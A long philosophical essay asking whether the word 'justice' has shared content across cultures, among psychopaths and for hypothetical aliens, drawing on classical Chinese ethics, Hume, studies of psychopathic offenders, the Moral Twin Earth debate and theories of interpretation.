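These findings cast doubt on a common method of studying moral disagreement, although they are not about words for justice. Suppose a researcher asks students in Beijing and Boston whether spitting in the street is immoral, and only those in Beijing say yes. The researcher may report a moral disagreement even if both groups think that spitting is rude, somewhat unhealthy and not very serious, and disagree only about which word to use. Chalmers would call this a verbal dispute. The method can also miss real disagreement, when people in two countries give the same answer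 to questions that mean different things.

### A concept without a word

People may have a concept of justice without having a word for it. English speakers have no common word that covers both nieces and nephews, but they have the concept and express it with a phrase. They can write a will that leaves equal amounts to all their siblings' children, and they notice if a lawyer leaves one out. To find out whether people have a concept, we need to know which distinctions they draw and what they infer from them. If people had no concept of justice at all, we should expect them not to distinguish between being wronged and suffering a misfortune, or between claiming what they are due and asking for a favor.

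Scholars of ancient China have argued for decades about whether people can have a concept without having a word for it. The philosopher Henry Rosemont held that we can attribute a concept to ancient writers only if their language had a word for it, and that classical Chinese had no word for "moral" or "rights". Bryan Van Norden calls this kind of inference the lexical fallacy. Erin Cline argues in *Confucius, Rawls, and the Sense of Justice* (2013) that the *Analects*, the collection of sayings attributed to Confucius, expresses a sense of justice even though none of its terms corresponds exactly to the English word.

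The closest classical Chinese word to "justice" is probably *yi*, which translators render as "righteousness", "duty", "appropriateness" or sometimes "justice". The followers of Mozi, a rival of the early Confucians, used it in an argument against aggressive war. Everyone agrees, they said, that a man who steals peaches acts contrary to *yi*, because he harms someone else to benefit himself. Stealing livestock is worse, and killing an innocent man to take his clothes is worse still. But when a ruler attacks a whole state, they said, gentlemen praise him and call his action *yi*. The Mohists compared these gentlemen to someone who calls a little black "black" and a lot of black "white".

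An English speaker can easily follow this argument. It starts from cases that all sides condemn, one of them very like Anscombe's example of punishing an innocent man, and appeals to consistency. The argument would make no sense if *yi* meant only good manners, or if everyone could apply it as they liked.

The Confucian philosopher Xunzi wrote something even closer to Justinian's formula. He observed that humans are weaker than oxen and slower than horses, yet put both to work because they can form communities. They can form communities because of *fen* (social divisions or allotments), and *yi* makes those divisions work. This gives *yi* roughly the role that Rawls assigned to the concept of justice, settling people's duties and their shares of what cooperation produces. Xunzi's conception was very different from Rawls's, since he thought the divisions should be hierarchical.

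*Yi* also covers conduct that English speakers would not discuss in terms of justice, such as a minister's proper behavior toward his ruler. A translator who wants to find justice in the texts can therefore select the passages that suit her. But "justice" also once covered more than it usually does now, as in Aristotle's broad sense. The important question here is whether the two words overlap in their central cases, and the Mohist argument is good evidence that they do.

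### What could still be empty

There is fairly strong evidence that the word "justice" has some content. Ross compared appeals to justice to banging on the table. If he were right about ordinary people, it would be odd that people around the world find inequality between two workers much more acceptable once they know that the better-paid one did more. The experiments make it hard to believe that people apply ideas of fairness arbitrarily, but they don't refute non-cognitivism, because Ross could answer that information changes feelings as well as beliefs.

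Whether people share any content for the word "justice" depends on how much agreement is required. If they had to weigh merit, need and luck in the same way, even Norwegians would not all share it. If they only had to treat like cases alike, Samburu and German children might both qualify, but this is Perelman's formal justice, which gives little guidance. Better candidates for shared content are judgments that particular acts are unjust, such as killing an innocent man for his clothes or taking the fruit of someone else's orchard. The experiments on dividing money don't test such cases, so someone who looked only at them would probably underestimate how much people agree about justice. Looking only at lists of universal values would lead to an overestimate.

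The word "justice" would be empty in another sense if a just rule had to be acceptable to everyone and no such rule existed. The egalitarians (27%) and libertarians (37%) in the survey favor different rules, but participants said what they would do, not what they could accept. Gaus's eligible set depends on which rules people prefer to having no rule, and a libertarian may well prefer equal shares to an endless quarrel. Participants also chose quickly during an interview, so we can infer little from their answers about where careful reasoning would lead them. The results do rule out one easy defense of the argument from similar minds, that people everywhere already agree on how to divide things and only need to notice it.

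Finally, people may disagree about where justice applies. The Machiguenga responders who blamed a low offer on bad luck may have had definite ideas about what relatives owe each other without thinking that an anonymous stranger owed them anything. Similar limits exist in societies with strong norms of fairness. A Canadian who would split $6 equally between two workers after a lottery probably doesn't think the winner of the national lottery must share the prize with everyone who bought a ticket.

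## Do people who do not care about justice have a different idea of it?

Most of the people in these surveys and experiments seem to care at least a little about fairness, even if they disagree about what it requires. Suppose the workshop hires a new clerk, Viktor, who puts the wages into envelopes and keeps 20 euros of Omar's whenever he is sure that Omar won't count the money. Omar finds out and tells him that this is unjust. Viktor doesn't argue, but no appeal to justice has ever moved him.

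One explanation is that Viktor has a different concept of justice. He might use "just" to mean something like "clever enough to succeed", in which case taking the money is just in his sense. Another is that he has the same concept as Omar but does not care about justice, in the way that someone can know the rules of chess and never want to play.

If Viktor is a competent user of the word "justice" and means something entirely different by it, there is no meaning that all competent users share. Merely not caring about justice wouldn't show this, because indifference isn't a view about what the word means. The commenter who proposed that justice is whatever people could agree on assumed that psychopaths are merely indifferent, but gave no evidence.

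### The sensible knave and the amoralist

Near the end of his *Enquiry*, Hume argues that virtue is in everyone's interest, but admits that justice may be an exception. He imagines a "sensible knave" who thinks that honesty is a good general rule, and that the wisest man follows it but takes advantage of its many exceptions. Hume doubts that any argument would satisfy someone who thinks like this and feels no reluctance to cheat. He adds only that knaves are often tempted to cheat too much and get caught, and that even the successful ones give up their peace of mind for things of little value.

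The knave can't have a rival concept of justice, or at least not only a rival one. He plans to be honest in general and dishonest when it pays, so he has to know which acts are honest and which aren't. If he thought stealing from Omar was just, he wouldn't regard it as an exception to his usual honesty.

Modern philosophers discuss a similar figure, the *amoralist*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* describes him as an apparently rational, strong-willed person who seems to make moral judgments but is completely indifferent to them. He matters in debates about *motivational internalism*, which in its simplest form holds that anyone who judges that she ought to do something must be at least somewhat motivated to do it. *Recent Work on Motivational Internalism* (Björklund, Björnsson and colleagues, 2011) explains how internalists respond to him. Some, following Hare,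 say that he uses moral words in an "inverted commas" sense. On this view, when Viktor calls his theft unjust, he means only that it is the sort of thing other people call unjust. Smith denies that the amoralist has mastered moral concepts, and compares him to someone blind from birth who applies color words correctly because a machine lets her feel differences in color on her skin.

Critics find these answers ad hoc, but neither implies that the amoralist has a rival concept of justice. If Viktor's "unjust" means "what people call unjust", he is relying on their concept, and he can't use the word to contradict them.

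If people who do not care about justice borrow the word's meaning from those who do, there may be a limit to how many can do so. Björklund and colleagues describe a thought experiment about a community whose members sort actions into "right" and "wrong" much as we do, but have never felt any inclination to act accordingly. Many philosophers are reluctant to say that these people make moral judgments, even if they would say it of one person who used to care and has stopped. Others would say it in both cases. When the philosopher Shaun Nichols asked people without philosophical training, most said that a psychopath could understand moral requirements without being motivated by them.

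### Would he take the pill?

*Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* suggests that a psychopath shares our moral standard if, fully informed, he would decide to take a pill that made him stop being a psychopath. Yudkowsky says he would take such a pill himself if he learned that his ability to care about others was damaged. In his theory, a person's morality includes the arguments that would sway him, so a psychopath who could be persuaded to take the pill is falling short of a standard he already has. If no argument would persuade him, he may have a different standard. Yudkowsky thinks we should be very slow to conclude this about a human being.

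One reader objected that only people who already care about others would want the pill. Yudkowsky answered that he had imagined an ability that was damaged, not missing, and that he would want to repair it because he valued humanity and didn't want to be cut off from it. Another reader asked whether he would also take a pill to care *less* if he turned out to care more than most people do. His wish not to be cut off from humanity seems to be a reason to take that pill too.

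Other readers worried that the test treats people as defective when they are only different. One asked whether Yudkowsky would tell a gay man that he would take a pill to change his orientation if he were fully informed. Another said that Yudkowsky's ability to believe in a personal god was damaged compared with most people's, and offered him a pill for it. Yudkowsky replied to the first reader that sexual orientation isn't among the values we would enforce on others. The reply is sensible, but we can't use it unless we already know which differences between people matter morally, and the pill doesn't help us find out.

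The test is also poor evidence about concepts, because its result depends on what sort of person someone wants to be. Viktor might refuse the pill because he understands justice and sees that caring about it would cost him 20 euros a week.

### Experiments with offenders

Psychopaths are the closest real people to the amoralist, so psychologists have studied what they know about right and wrong. Clinicians usually identify psychopaths using the Psychopathy Checklist. They draw on interviews and records to score traits such as shallow emotions, lack of remorse and impulsiveness, as well as criminal history.

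In 1995 the psychologist James Blair tested ten psychopaths and ten other offenders, all in British high-security hospitals, on a task that other researchers had designed for children. Children as young as three say that talking in class would be all right if the teacher allowed it, but that hitting someone would still be wrong. Psychologists call talking in class a conventional offense and hitting a moral one. *Psychopaths and blame* (Levy 2014) explains that the psychopaths failed to draw this distinction because they tended to treat every offense as wrong whatever the authorities said. Blair had not predicted this, and he suspected that they were trying to look reformed in the hope of an early release. If so, their answers are weak evidence about their own concepts.

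To remove this incentive, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (*Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, 2012) told 109 offenders that half of the acts on a list were wrong regardless of the rules, and asked them to pick out which. An offender's total psychopathy score didn't predict how well he did, but his IQ and some components of the score did. The researchers concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to say psychopaths can't know what is morally wrong.

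Levy objects that the new task asked offenders what most people would think, which someone can know without agreeing. An anthropologist can learn which acts a society condemns without condemning them herself. Levy thinks psychopaths may know the rules in this way but not believe that the rules against causing distress are binding. This matters a great deal for Levy's subject, whether we should blame them, but less for whether they share the content of our moral terms. An anthropologist who can sort new cases correctly has understood much of what the local word means, and so has Viktor if he can do the same.

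Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser reached a bolder conclusion in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (2010). They gave 21 dilemmas to 14 psychopaths, 23 other offenders and 35 men with no convictions. In one dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a man off a footbridge to stop it. All three groups were less willing to cause harm with their own hands than from a distance, such as by flipping a switch, and the researchers found no significant differences between the groups. But with only 14 psychopaths, they could easily have missed a real difference. In four dilemmas, the psychopaths endorsed the harmful act 20–40% more often than the others did. The researchers also asked "Would you do it?", which is a question about behavior, not about what is right.

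The wording of the question can affect the result. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* reports a study in which 102 students said both whether an act was acceptable and whether they would do it. Students with more psychopathic traits were more willing to harm someone for a greater benefit, but no more likely to call this acceptable. We should expect this from people who have the ordinary standard but are less moved by it. However, students who score high on a questionnaire may not be much like psychopaths in prison.

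Other researchers have found differences in judgment too. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) found that psychopaths judged accidental harms more permissible than other offenders did. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes an online study that asked some Americans whether they personally found an act acceptable and others whether society would. The study's results suggest that people with more psychopathic traits differ both in their own standards and in their understanding of society's. Levy also reports that, on a questionnaire about what matters morally, psychopaths give less weight to harm and fairness than other people do, but about the same weight to authority, loyalty and purity.

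People can differ in these ways and still share the same idea of justice. People in Los Angeles and on Yasawa also disagree about how much an accident excuses, and we can describe this as a disagreement about how much intentions matter. A psychopath who says that fairness matters little may understand the word as everyone else does. If he meant something different by it, his low rating wouldn't be evidence that he cares less about fairness.

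Sinnott-Armstrong, who helped run the forced-choice study, now thinks that psychopaths use moral language in inverted commas. In *Are Psychopaths Responsible?*, he describes experiments in which prisoners with low psychopathy scores had an automatic negative response to words like "murder" in under a second. The effect was weak or absent in prisoners with high scores, although they responded normally to unpleasant words unrelated to morality. This is good evidence that they lack a feeling that usually accompanies moral judgment. Whether they also lack the concept depends on whether the feeling is part of it, which philosophers were already debating.

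Psychopaths may also differ less from other people than their reputation suggests. In 2016 Marshall and colleagues combined 23 studies and found a correlation of only 0.10 between psychopathy and performance on tests of moral reasoning, so psychopathy accounts for about 1% of the variation in performance. In 2020 Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen, Jarkko Jalava and Stephanie Griffiths reviewed the evidence and found little support for the common belief that people with high checklist scores have no conscience.

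The diagnosis may not describe a single kind of person. *Rational, emotional, or both?* found no meaningful connection between offenders' total scores and their moral decisions, but the components of the score had different and sometimes opposite effects. Two people with the same total could therefore be unusual in different ways.

On the whole, the evidence favors the view that people who do not care about justice do not have a different idea of it. Psychopaths mostly sort right from wrong as other people do when they have no reason to exaggerate, but they seem to give less weight to other people's suffering. It is still unclear whether they fully share the ordinary concept or only know how other people apply it. Most of the experiments also had participants judge what was wrong or acceptable, and very few had them judge what was just.

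### Can an agreement test leave them out?

Even if Viktor does not threaten shared content, he is a problem for the view that a rule is just only if everyone could accept it. Sinnott-Armstrong estimates that psychopaths make up less than 1% of the population. If the figure were 1%, a random group of 50 people would have about a 40% chance of including at least one psychopath, and humanity would include about 80 million. If even one of them rejected every rule, no rule would be acceptable to everyone.

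Someone who doesn't care about justice may still have reasons to want rules. The knave is glad there is a rule against theft, because it protects his own property and because honest people are easier to rob. He accepts most of the rules other people accept, if accepting a rule just means preferring it to no rule. But he may accept none of them if it also means being ready to feel guilty for breaking them, as Gaus requires.

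On the more demanding standard, the test can work only if it leaves Viktor out. Leaving him out *because* he rejects the rules would be circular, since any rule is acceptable to everyone if the people who reject it don't count. The commenter counted only people who honestly seek justice, which excludes Viktor but uses justice to define justice. Scanlon's description is better because it counts people who are looking for principles that others with the same aim could accept. We can explain this aim without saying which rules are just, and we can find out whether Viktor has it before asking him about pay by the crate.

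The philosopher Gary Watson gives another possible reason to leave psychopaths out. According to *Psychopaths and Symmetry* (Talbert 2021), Watson thinks that they lack the capacity for moral reciprocity, or mutual recognition, and that we can't intelligibly hold people who lack it to basic moral demands. Excluding psychopaths for this reason isn't circular either, as long as we have evidence of the incapacity besides their disagreement with us. One of Yudkowsky's readers had a similar worry about Chappell's "fully reasonable" agents, and suspected that Chappell had drawn the boundaries of reasonableness to fit his own values, or those of his culture or species.

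A fair test would have to include Yancy, who tries to justify equal shares to Zaire and fails, and an early opponent of slavery whom nobody else agrees with. It should also include people who feel little empathy but take other people's claims seriously for another reason, such as believing that God commands it. So a diagnosis or a cold temperament is not enough to exclude someone.

If the test leaves Viktor out, it is less clear what Omar can say to him. Watson thinks a psychopath can be cruel, but that it isn't appropriate to hold him accountable. Talbert disagrees. A man who robs a shop because he wants a beer, and doesn't see the owner's pain as a reason to stop, has judged what that pain is worth. Talbert thinks the owner can reasonably resent this, even if the robber was incapable of seeing it differently. If that is right, Omar can reasonably resent the theft too. But he would be holding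 Viktor to a rule that Viktor had no part in accepting, and would need some other explanation of why it applies to Viktor.

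## Could an alien mean the same thing by "justice"?

Viktor learned the word "unjust" from people who care about justice, so he can borrow its meaning from them though he doesn't care about it himself, but an alien can't. Suppose aliens visit the workshop and look over the six ways of dividing the 1,200 euros. They point to the row that gives Lena 600 euros because she belongs to the owner's family, and call it *drell*. They scold anyone who pays wages any other way and expect him to explain himself. They also think it perfectly *drell* to hang an innocent commoner if a nobleman asks for it. A linguist compiling a dictionary of their language has to decide whether to translate *drell* as "just".

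The linguist's evidence about *drell* conflicts. The aliens use the word as English speakers use "just", to assign shares and duties and to blame people who ignore them, but they apply it to very different things. The classical Chinese word *yi* is easier to translate because its role and the things it applies to both support the same translation. To translate *drell*, the linguist needs to know which kind of evidence matters more.

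### Moral Twin Earth

Richard Boyd's *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988) suggests finding what a word refers to by looking at what causes people to use it as they do. Most people's beliefs about "water", for example, come from drinking and washing in H₂O, so the word refers to H₂O. Hilary Putnam had imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where a different chemical looks and tastes the same and fills the seas. Its inhabitants call that chemical "water", and their word refers to it rather than to H₂O. If one of them says "water isn't H₂O", he isn't contradicting anyone on Earth who says it is.

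Boyd thought moral words work the same way. Roughly, "good" refers to a property if that property tends, over time, to make people's beliefs about what is good approximately true of it. He suspected that goodness is a cluster of things that satisfy human needs, such as friendship, health and control over one's own life. His account would explain how people with very different theories of goodness can talk about the same thing, and why they might have to discover what it is.

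Horgan and Timmons (1996), in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, summarize Boyd's theory as the claim that each moral word refers to the one natural property that causally regulates how human beings use it. A few years earlier, they had devised a thought experiment against it. In Chappell's version, from *Moral Twin Earth* (2011), the property of maximizing happiness regulates praise and blame on Earth. On Moral Twin Earth, a society much like ours, conformity to Kant's categorical imperative regulates them instead. If breaking a certain promise would make people slightly happier overall, people on Earth call breaking it "right", while people on Moral Twin Earth call it "wrong".

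If Boyd is right, the two peoples are talking about different properties, and both may be speaking the truth. Yet they seem to disagree, unlike people talking about two different liquids. Horgan and Timmons conclude that a translator of moral words should look at how the words guide action, whatever property regulates their use. On that view, the linguist has good reason to translate *drell* as a moral word. She would need more specific evidence to choose "just" over "right" or "polite", but the aliens' use of *drell* to decide who gets what might be enough.

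According to *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, many philosophers think this objection makes any theory it applies to hopeless. Others resist it. *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth* (2014) discusses critics who accept that the two peoples don't disagree. Geirsson, in *Moral Twin Earth, Intuitions, and Kind Terms*, argues that they can genuinely disagree about morality even if their words refer to different things. Elliott and Isserow defend analytic naturalism, which holds that moral words mean the same as some description in natural terms, and argue that disagreement between communities creates no special problem for it.

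The thought experiment is also less useful for thinking about aliens than its name suggests, because the inhabitants of Moral Twin Earth are nearly human. This may be why we so readily hear them as disagreeing with us. We might be less sure that a species was disagreeing with us if its "blame" only loosely resembled ours.

### Samples of the same moral kind

Sayre-McCord (1997), in *'Good' On Twin Earth*, keeps the idea that a word's meaning depends on what causes people to use it, but changes the test for whether two things are of the same kind. We use chemistry to decide whether two samples are both water. He thinks we use moral theory, not science, to decide whether two acts are both good. On his view, the word "good" on Moral Twin Earth means what ours does if the things that regulate its use really are good, even if a scientist would classify them differently from the things that regulate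 ours.

His evidence is that people's views about translation vary with their moral theories. A hedonist, who believes that goodness is only pleasure, should say that people who respond to something other than pleasure don't mean "good". People who can't accept this about Moral Twin Earth tend to reject hedonism too.

Sayre-McCord applies the same idea to "justice". Followers of Rawls, utilitarians and egalitarians look for different features in an institution, but we take them all to be talking about justice because we think their criteria arose in response to examples of one thing. He contrasts them with an imagined community that uses "justice" to guide action but applies it only to whatever fits its existing social rules, when neither the rules nor anything that fits them is even approximately just. He thinks its members are talking about what is socially approved. We would still object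 to how they live, but that would be a conflict of attitudes, not a disagreement about justice.

People can mean justice even if they are usually wrong about what is just, since ideology, ignorance and self-interest may distort their judgment. Someone who calls everything that glitters "gold" might still mean gold, if he would change his mind after learning more about the things he had collected. So the linguist could tell the aliens more about the commoner they hanged, such as what he had done for others and what he suffered, and see whether this makes them doubt that the hanging was drell.

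This account also allows "justice" to be empty, as "phlogiston" is. Jeremy Bentham called talk of natural rights nonsense, and Sayre-McCord takes him to mean that it refers to nothing that the best moral theory would recognize. The same might be true of "justice", though Sayre-McCord is optimistic about moral theory.

The drawback is that the linguist has to know what is just before she can translate *drell*. If she thinks that rank entitles people to more, she will be more inclined to translate it as "just" than if she agrees with Ruth or Omar. An alien linguist who consulted the best theory of drellness would probably conclude that the English word "just" doesn't mean *drell*. Sayre-McCord can answer that only one of the theories is the best *moral* theory, but the aliens could make a similar claim about their own.

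### Interpretation that maximizes truth

Dogramaci (2021), in *Are We Playing a Moral Lottery?*, starts with *theories of content determination*, accounts of the non-mental facts that fix what a creature's thoughts and words are about. He wants to answer a skeptical argument. If twenty people all disagree with one another about morality, and none has a special reason to trust himself, each has at best one chance in twenty of being right. The philosopher Sharon Street argues that evolution makes the odds far worse, because it might have produced creatures who praise infanticide, value plants above people, or consider something's being purple a reason to scream at it. If all these creatures contradict us, our own moral beliefs seem about as likely to be right as a ticket in an enormous lottery is to win.

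But they contradict us only if they share our moral concepts, and Dogramaci doesn't think anyone has shown that they do. He has no firm intuition that we would disagree with such creatures, and he cites surveys in which many people saw no real disagreement between rival moral communities.

One principle he considers, *Truth-Max*, holds that, within certain constraints, the correct assignment of contents to a creature's beliefs is the one that makes as many of them true as possible. This is a claim about how beliefs get their contents, not advice to be generous when interpreting others. It allows for serious error. If someone kidnapped you tonight and wired your brain to a computer, most of your beliefs about your surroundings would be false at first, though in time your thoughts would come to be about your new environment. Most of what the aliens say about wages and hangings would be false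 if *drell* meant "just", but true if it meant something like "in accordance with rank", so Truth-Max supports the second translation.

Street and Gilbert Harman use this kind of reasoning to support relativism. Einstein discovered that two events are simultaneous only relative to a frame of reference, but Harman thinks it would be mean-spirited to conclude that everyone's earlier judgments of simultaneity were false. He and Street think people's reasons are likewise relative to their moral frameworks or attitudes. According to Street, if the Roman emperor Caligula enjoyed torturing people and his attitudes were perfectly coherent, he would have no reason to stop, which is hard to accept.

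Dogramaci thinks they have missed an alternative, which he calls *conceptual diversity*. On this view, each moral community has its own concept, which correctly applies to the things the community typically applies it to. The community's moral code helps determine which concept it has, but the code isn't part of what the concept is about. In the same way, "snow is white" is true partly because of what English words mean, but the sentence is about snow, not English. So when we say that Caligula has a reason to stop, we speak truly, whatever his attitudes are.

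The same goes for the aliens. They are right when they call Lena's 600 euros *drell*, and Ruth may also be right if she calls the payment unjust. They have different concepts, so they don't contradict each other. Aztecs said true things about avocados and ancient Egyptians said true things about olives, but that doesn't make the truth about food relative.

On Dogramaci's view, Ruth and Omar can still disagree, because he assigns concepts to whole communities. A racist congressman doesn't have a private concept that makes him right. But Dogramaci also thinks human history contains many moral communities with different concepts. In one of his examples, an Aztec considers it permissible to cut out a sacrificial victim's heart, while an Egyptian permits only sacrifices that leave the heart in the mummified body. He thinks both could be speaking the truth.

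This is harder to accept than the conclusion about aliens. Suppose a slave-owning society had called slavery "just" for centuries. By the same reasoning, the defenders of slavery might have been right in their own sense of the word, and an early opponent from the same community would have been wrong. Dogramaci could reply that a moral community extends over a long time and may include the opponent's descendants, who agreed with him. But he admits that the boundaries of communities are hard to specify, and whether the opponent was wrong depends on where they lie. Horgan and Timmons call a form of relativism *chauvinistic* if it ties meaning so closely to one group's usage that real disagreements disappear, and they would surely apply the term to conceptual diversity.

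### Interpretation that maximizes rationality

A rival principle, which David Lewis pioneered, is that the correct assignment of contents makes a creature's beliefs and actions as rational as possible. Dogramaci calls it *Rationality-Max*. The creature's beliefs should fit its evidence, and its actions should make sense given what it believes and wants. This principle lets us attribute false beliefs more readily, because a rational person can still be wrong, as when a juror trusts a skillfully forged document.

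The philosopher Robbie Williams argued in 2018 that this principle explains why the two peoples in the thought experiment really disagree. To illustrate, he pretends that Kant's theory is true and that a word means "wrong" if people move directly from applying it to blaming someone. He then describes two utilitarians.

Sally (not the Sally who argued with Bob) has considered many cases and discussed them with people she trusts. She has concluded, mistakenly but responsibly, that acts are wrong when they fail to maximize happiness. If by "wrong" she just meant "fails to maximize happiness", her beliefs would be true, but she would be blaming people for something that, if Kant is right, doesn't in itself deserve blame. If she means *wrong*, many of her beliefs are false, but she has respectable reasons for them, and her blame makes sense. The second interpretation makes her more rational, so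 she contradicts a follower of Kant.

Suzy also blames people for what she calls "wrong", but she infers "this is wrong" directly from "this fails to maximize happiness", without needing a theory, much as other people infer "he is unmarried" from "he is a bachelor". If she means *wrong*, this inference is irrational. If she means only "fails to maximize happiness", the inference is fine but her blame is irrational. Neither interpretation is better overall, so there is no fact about which is correct. Williams considers Suzy very strange and thinks that ordinary moral mistakes are like Sally's. If so, communities with rival moralities usually do disagree, and the lottery problem returns.

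Dogramaci replies that Suzy isn't strange. Bentham thought that utilitarianism was true by definition, and most people judge as quickly as Suzy does. For example, someone who sees a pork chop and thinks it's fine to eat hasn't consulted a theory about animals. Horgan and Timmons also didn't ask anyone to imagine a planet full of conscientious people who had all reasoned carefully and made the same mistake.

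Dogramaci also doubts that Sally is possible. Some philosophers hold that the basic evidence for moral beliefs consists of non-moral facts, such as who would be harmed. If they are right, Sally's false theory goes against her evidence, and believing it isn't rational, however hard she tried. Williams's argument needs an account of moral evidence that rules this out. And if a community's evidence consists of moral intuitions that already involve its own concepts, maximizing rationality could give different communities different concepts, just as maximizing truth does. Dogramaci doesn't endorse any theory of moral evidence. He claims only that neither principle gives us a good argument that rival communities disagree, not that they never do.

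Dogramaci's point about the pork chop is less convincing than the rest. A driver who brakes at a red light isn't thinking about traffic law, but he can still realize that the light is broken. Likewise, people can make a moral judgment instantly and still treat it as open to challenge. The insulin example suggests that even people who equate fairness with equal shares don't treat this as true by definition. So people probably disagree about justice more often than Dogramaci suggests.

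The linguist can ask the aliens whether someone could accept that a payment follows rank and still wonder whether it is *drell*. If they find the question as silly as asking whether bachelors are married, *drell* probably means only "in accordance with rank". If they have been arguing about it for centuries, "just" is a better translation.

### Pebbles and paperclips

Yudkowsky had already reached a conclusion much like Dogramaci's about very strange minds. In his story *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008), a species cares above all about gathering pebbles into correct heaps. Its members can't say what makes a heap correct, but the reader can work out that correct heaps contain a prime number of pebbles. Two of these creatures might argue about a heap of 91 until somebody arranged it in seven rows of 13, showing one of them that he was mistaken. A human can agree that 89 is prime and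 91 isn't, yet see no reason to build either heap, and she wouldn't be disagreeing with the pebble-sorters about anything.

The paperclip machine and the pencil machine in *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* are in the same position. Yudkowsky argues that if we remove every particular standard from "should", they have nothing left to disagree about. One reader commented that if he had held different values, he would have believed just as firmly that they were the best. Yudkowsky answered that he would instead have believed, correctly, that they were "frooter" than other values.

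Chappell rejects this. In a later exchange with Yudkowsky's readers, he agreed that aliens might never come to share our values, and that some intelligent agents might have no concept of "ought". But he thought that a radically different agent could share our concept and still disagree with us about everything that falls under it, because having the concept means aiming at a standard independent of one's own mind. "Ought" would then mean the same thing to everyone who reasons about what they ought to do, and aliens who thought they ought to eat babies would be wrong.

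One reader imagined an agent that wants to write the first thousand Fibonacci numbers, except the 137th, on the Moon in mile-high digits. It would ignore anyone who called the omission arbitrary, since listening wouldn't help it reach its goal. Chappell answered that calling a decision irrational is a distinctive kind of criticism, not just a claim that the decision fails to serve the agent's goals. So the agent's indifference doesn't refute the criticism.

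Yudkowsky and Chappell may have different creatures in mind. A paperclip machine, as people usually describe it, never wonders whether paperclips are worth making. It may therefore have no opinion about what anyone ought to do, and Chappell could agree that it has no moral disagreement with the pencil machine. A harder case is a pebble-sorter who grants that prime heaps are correct and asks whether her people should spend their lives on heaps. She doesn't seem to be asking about prime numbers. Yudkowsky would have to say that her "should" still stands for something in her own psychology. Chappell can treat her question as a real question about what her people should do, but he then needs to explain what connects her word to the same standard as ours.

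### Could a mind be too strange to interpret?

Some philosophers doubt that a mind could be as foreign as these stories suggest. In 1959 Neil Wilson named the *principle of charity*, the idea that we should take a speaker's words to refer to whatever makes most of his statements true. W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson made the principle famous, and Davidson extended it from beliefs to values.

Davidson imagined an interpreter who starts with only a creature's sounds and movements and has to work out what it believes, wants and means, all at once. If she sees an alien carry a pebble to a heap, she can conclude that it wants a correct heap only by assuming much else, for example that it has noticed the pebble and would rather succeed than fail. She can make sense of an odd preference only if she finds the alien's other attitudes largely reasonable. If she saw nothing worth choosing in anything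 the alien did, she would have no reason to think it was making choices. Davidson concluded that we can interpret a creature only if it shares many of our values.

Davidson may be right that there must be some overlap, even though readers easily understand the pebble-sorters without sharing their greatest passion. Yudkowsky also gives the pebble-sorters philosophers and wars, which make them seem much more human than their interest in heaps does. But the overlap needn't include justice. A species of solitary hunters might value food, safety and accurate information as we do, and have no word for what anyone is due.

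Both of Dogramaci's principles assume that the creature has beliefs, and applying Rationality-Max also requires knowing its evidence and actions. Shamik Dasgupta's *The Metaethics of AI* is about minds that our psychological categories may not fit. If something had states that guided its behavior but weren't beliefs or desires, we couldn't ask which interpretation made most of its beliefs true. It might produce the word "unjust" in all the appropriate situations, yet there might be no fact about whether it meant what we mean.

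### Which word should we follow?

Suppose the linguist decides that *drell* and "just" are different concepts, and that each guides the actions of those who use it. In *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017), Matti Eklund asks how we could know that our own concepts are the right ones to use. The question is hard even to state, because "right" is one of the words in question. If Ruth asks whether it is right to be guided by justice, the answer may well be yes, but the alien can also get a yes by asking whether it is drell to be guided by drellness.

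Dogramaci accepts what Eklund calls the complacent reaction, which is that there is no further question about which concepts are really the right ones. We can feel lucky to have concepts that condemn cruelty, but in his view nothing beyond our own word "right" could settle whether they are the right concepts.

Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, thinks that a practical question remains. He imagines a visitor to Moral Twin Earth who knows everything about both moralities and could save five people by killing one. She knows that she ought to kill him and that she "twin-ought" not to, but she still has to decide whether to do it. Replying that she ought to do what she ought to do doesn't settle the question, because she also twin-ought to do what she twin-ought to do.

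Eklund gives a good reason to doubt that we could break the tie by showing that one of the two properties is more fundamental in nature. Suppose that two communities use "tasty" for different foods, and that everything one of them calls tasty contains a particular chemical element. Its word would then pick out a more fundamental property, but nobody would conclude that its members had better taste in food. Clarke-Doane infers that no fact about what we ought to do can settle what to do, and that the only people who escape this problem are non-cognitivists who treat judging what one ought to do as a way of deciding what to do.

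If he is right, learning that they don't contradict each other would do little to help Ruth and the aliens live together. Suppose one of the aliens takes a job in the workshop. Ruth can agree that paying by rank is drell, and the alien can agree that it is unjust. Neither would be saying anything false, but they would still have to divide the 1,200 euros. They might find a rule they both prefer to having none, but learning each other's words wouldn't be enough to find it.

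## Would justice hold between beings with different needs and powers?

Suppose the aliens stay for years and learn to use "just" as well as anyone in the workshop. They would then know what Ruth meant if she called something they did to her unjust. But justice might not apply between her and them. Hume similarly thought it would not apply among people with unlimited amounts of everything.

### What has to be true before justice applies

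The case of unlimited abundance comes from *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, where Hume changes one fact at a time about people or their surroundings and asks what would become of justice. He wants to prove that justice comes entirely from its usefulness to the public. If so, it should lapse wherever it would be useless, and he thinks it does:

| What Hume changes | His example | What happens |
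|---|---|---|
| Nature supplies more than anyone wants | Air and water | Nobody thinks of owning anything |
| People care about everyone as much as themselves | Married couples, roughly | Nobody needs promises or boundary stones |
| Most people will die even if they keep the rules | A starving city under siege | People may take what they need to survive |
| Other people respect no rules | A good man among ruffians | He may arm himself with anyone's sword |
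| Nobody needs anybody else | Solitary beings who reproduce alone | Justice never arises |

Ordinary life falls between these extremes. Goods are scarce, but people can produce more by working. They favor themselves and their friends, but they can learn the advantages of treating others fairly. Rawls later called conditions like these the *circumstances of justice*.

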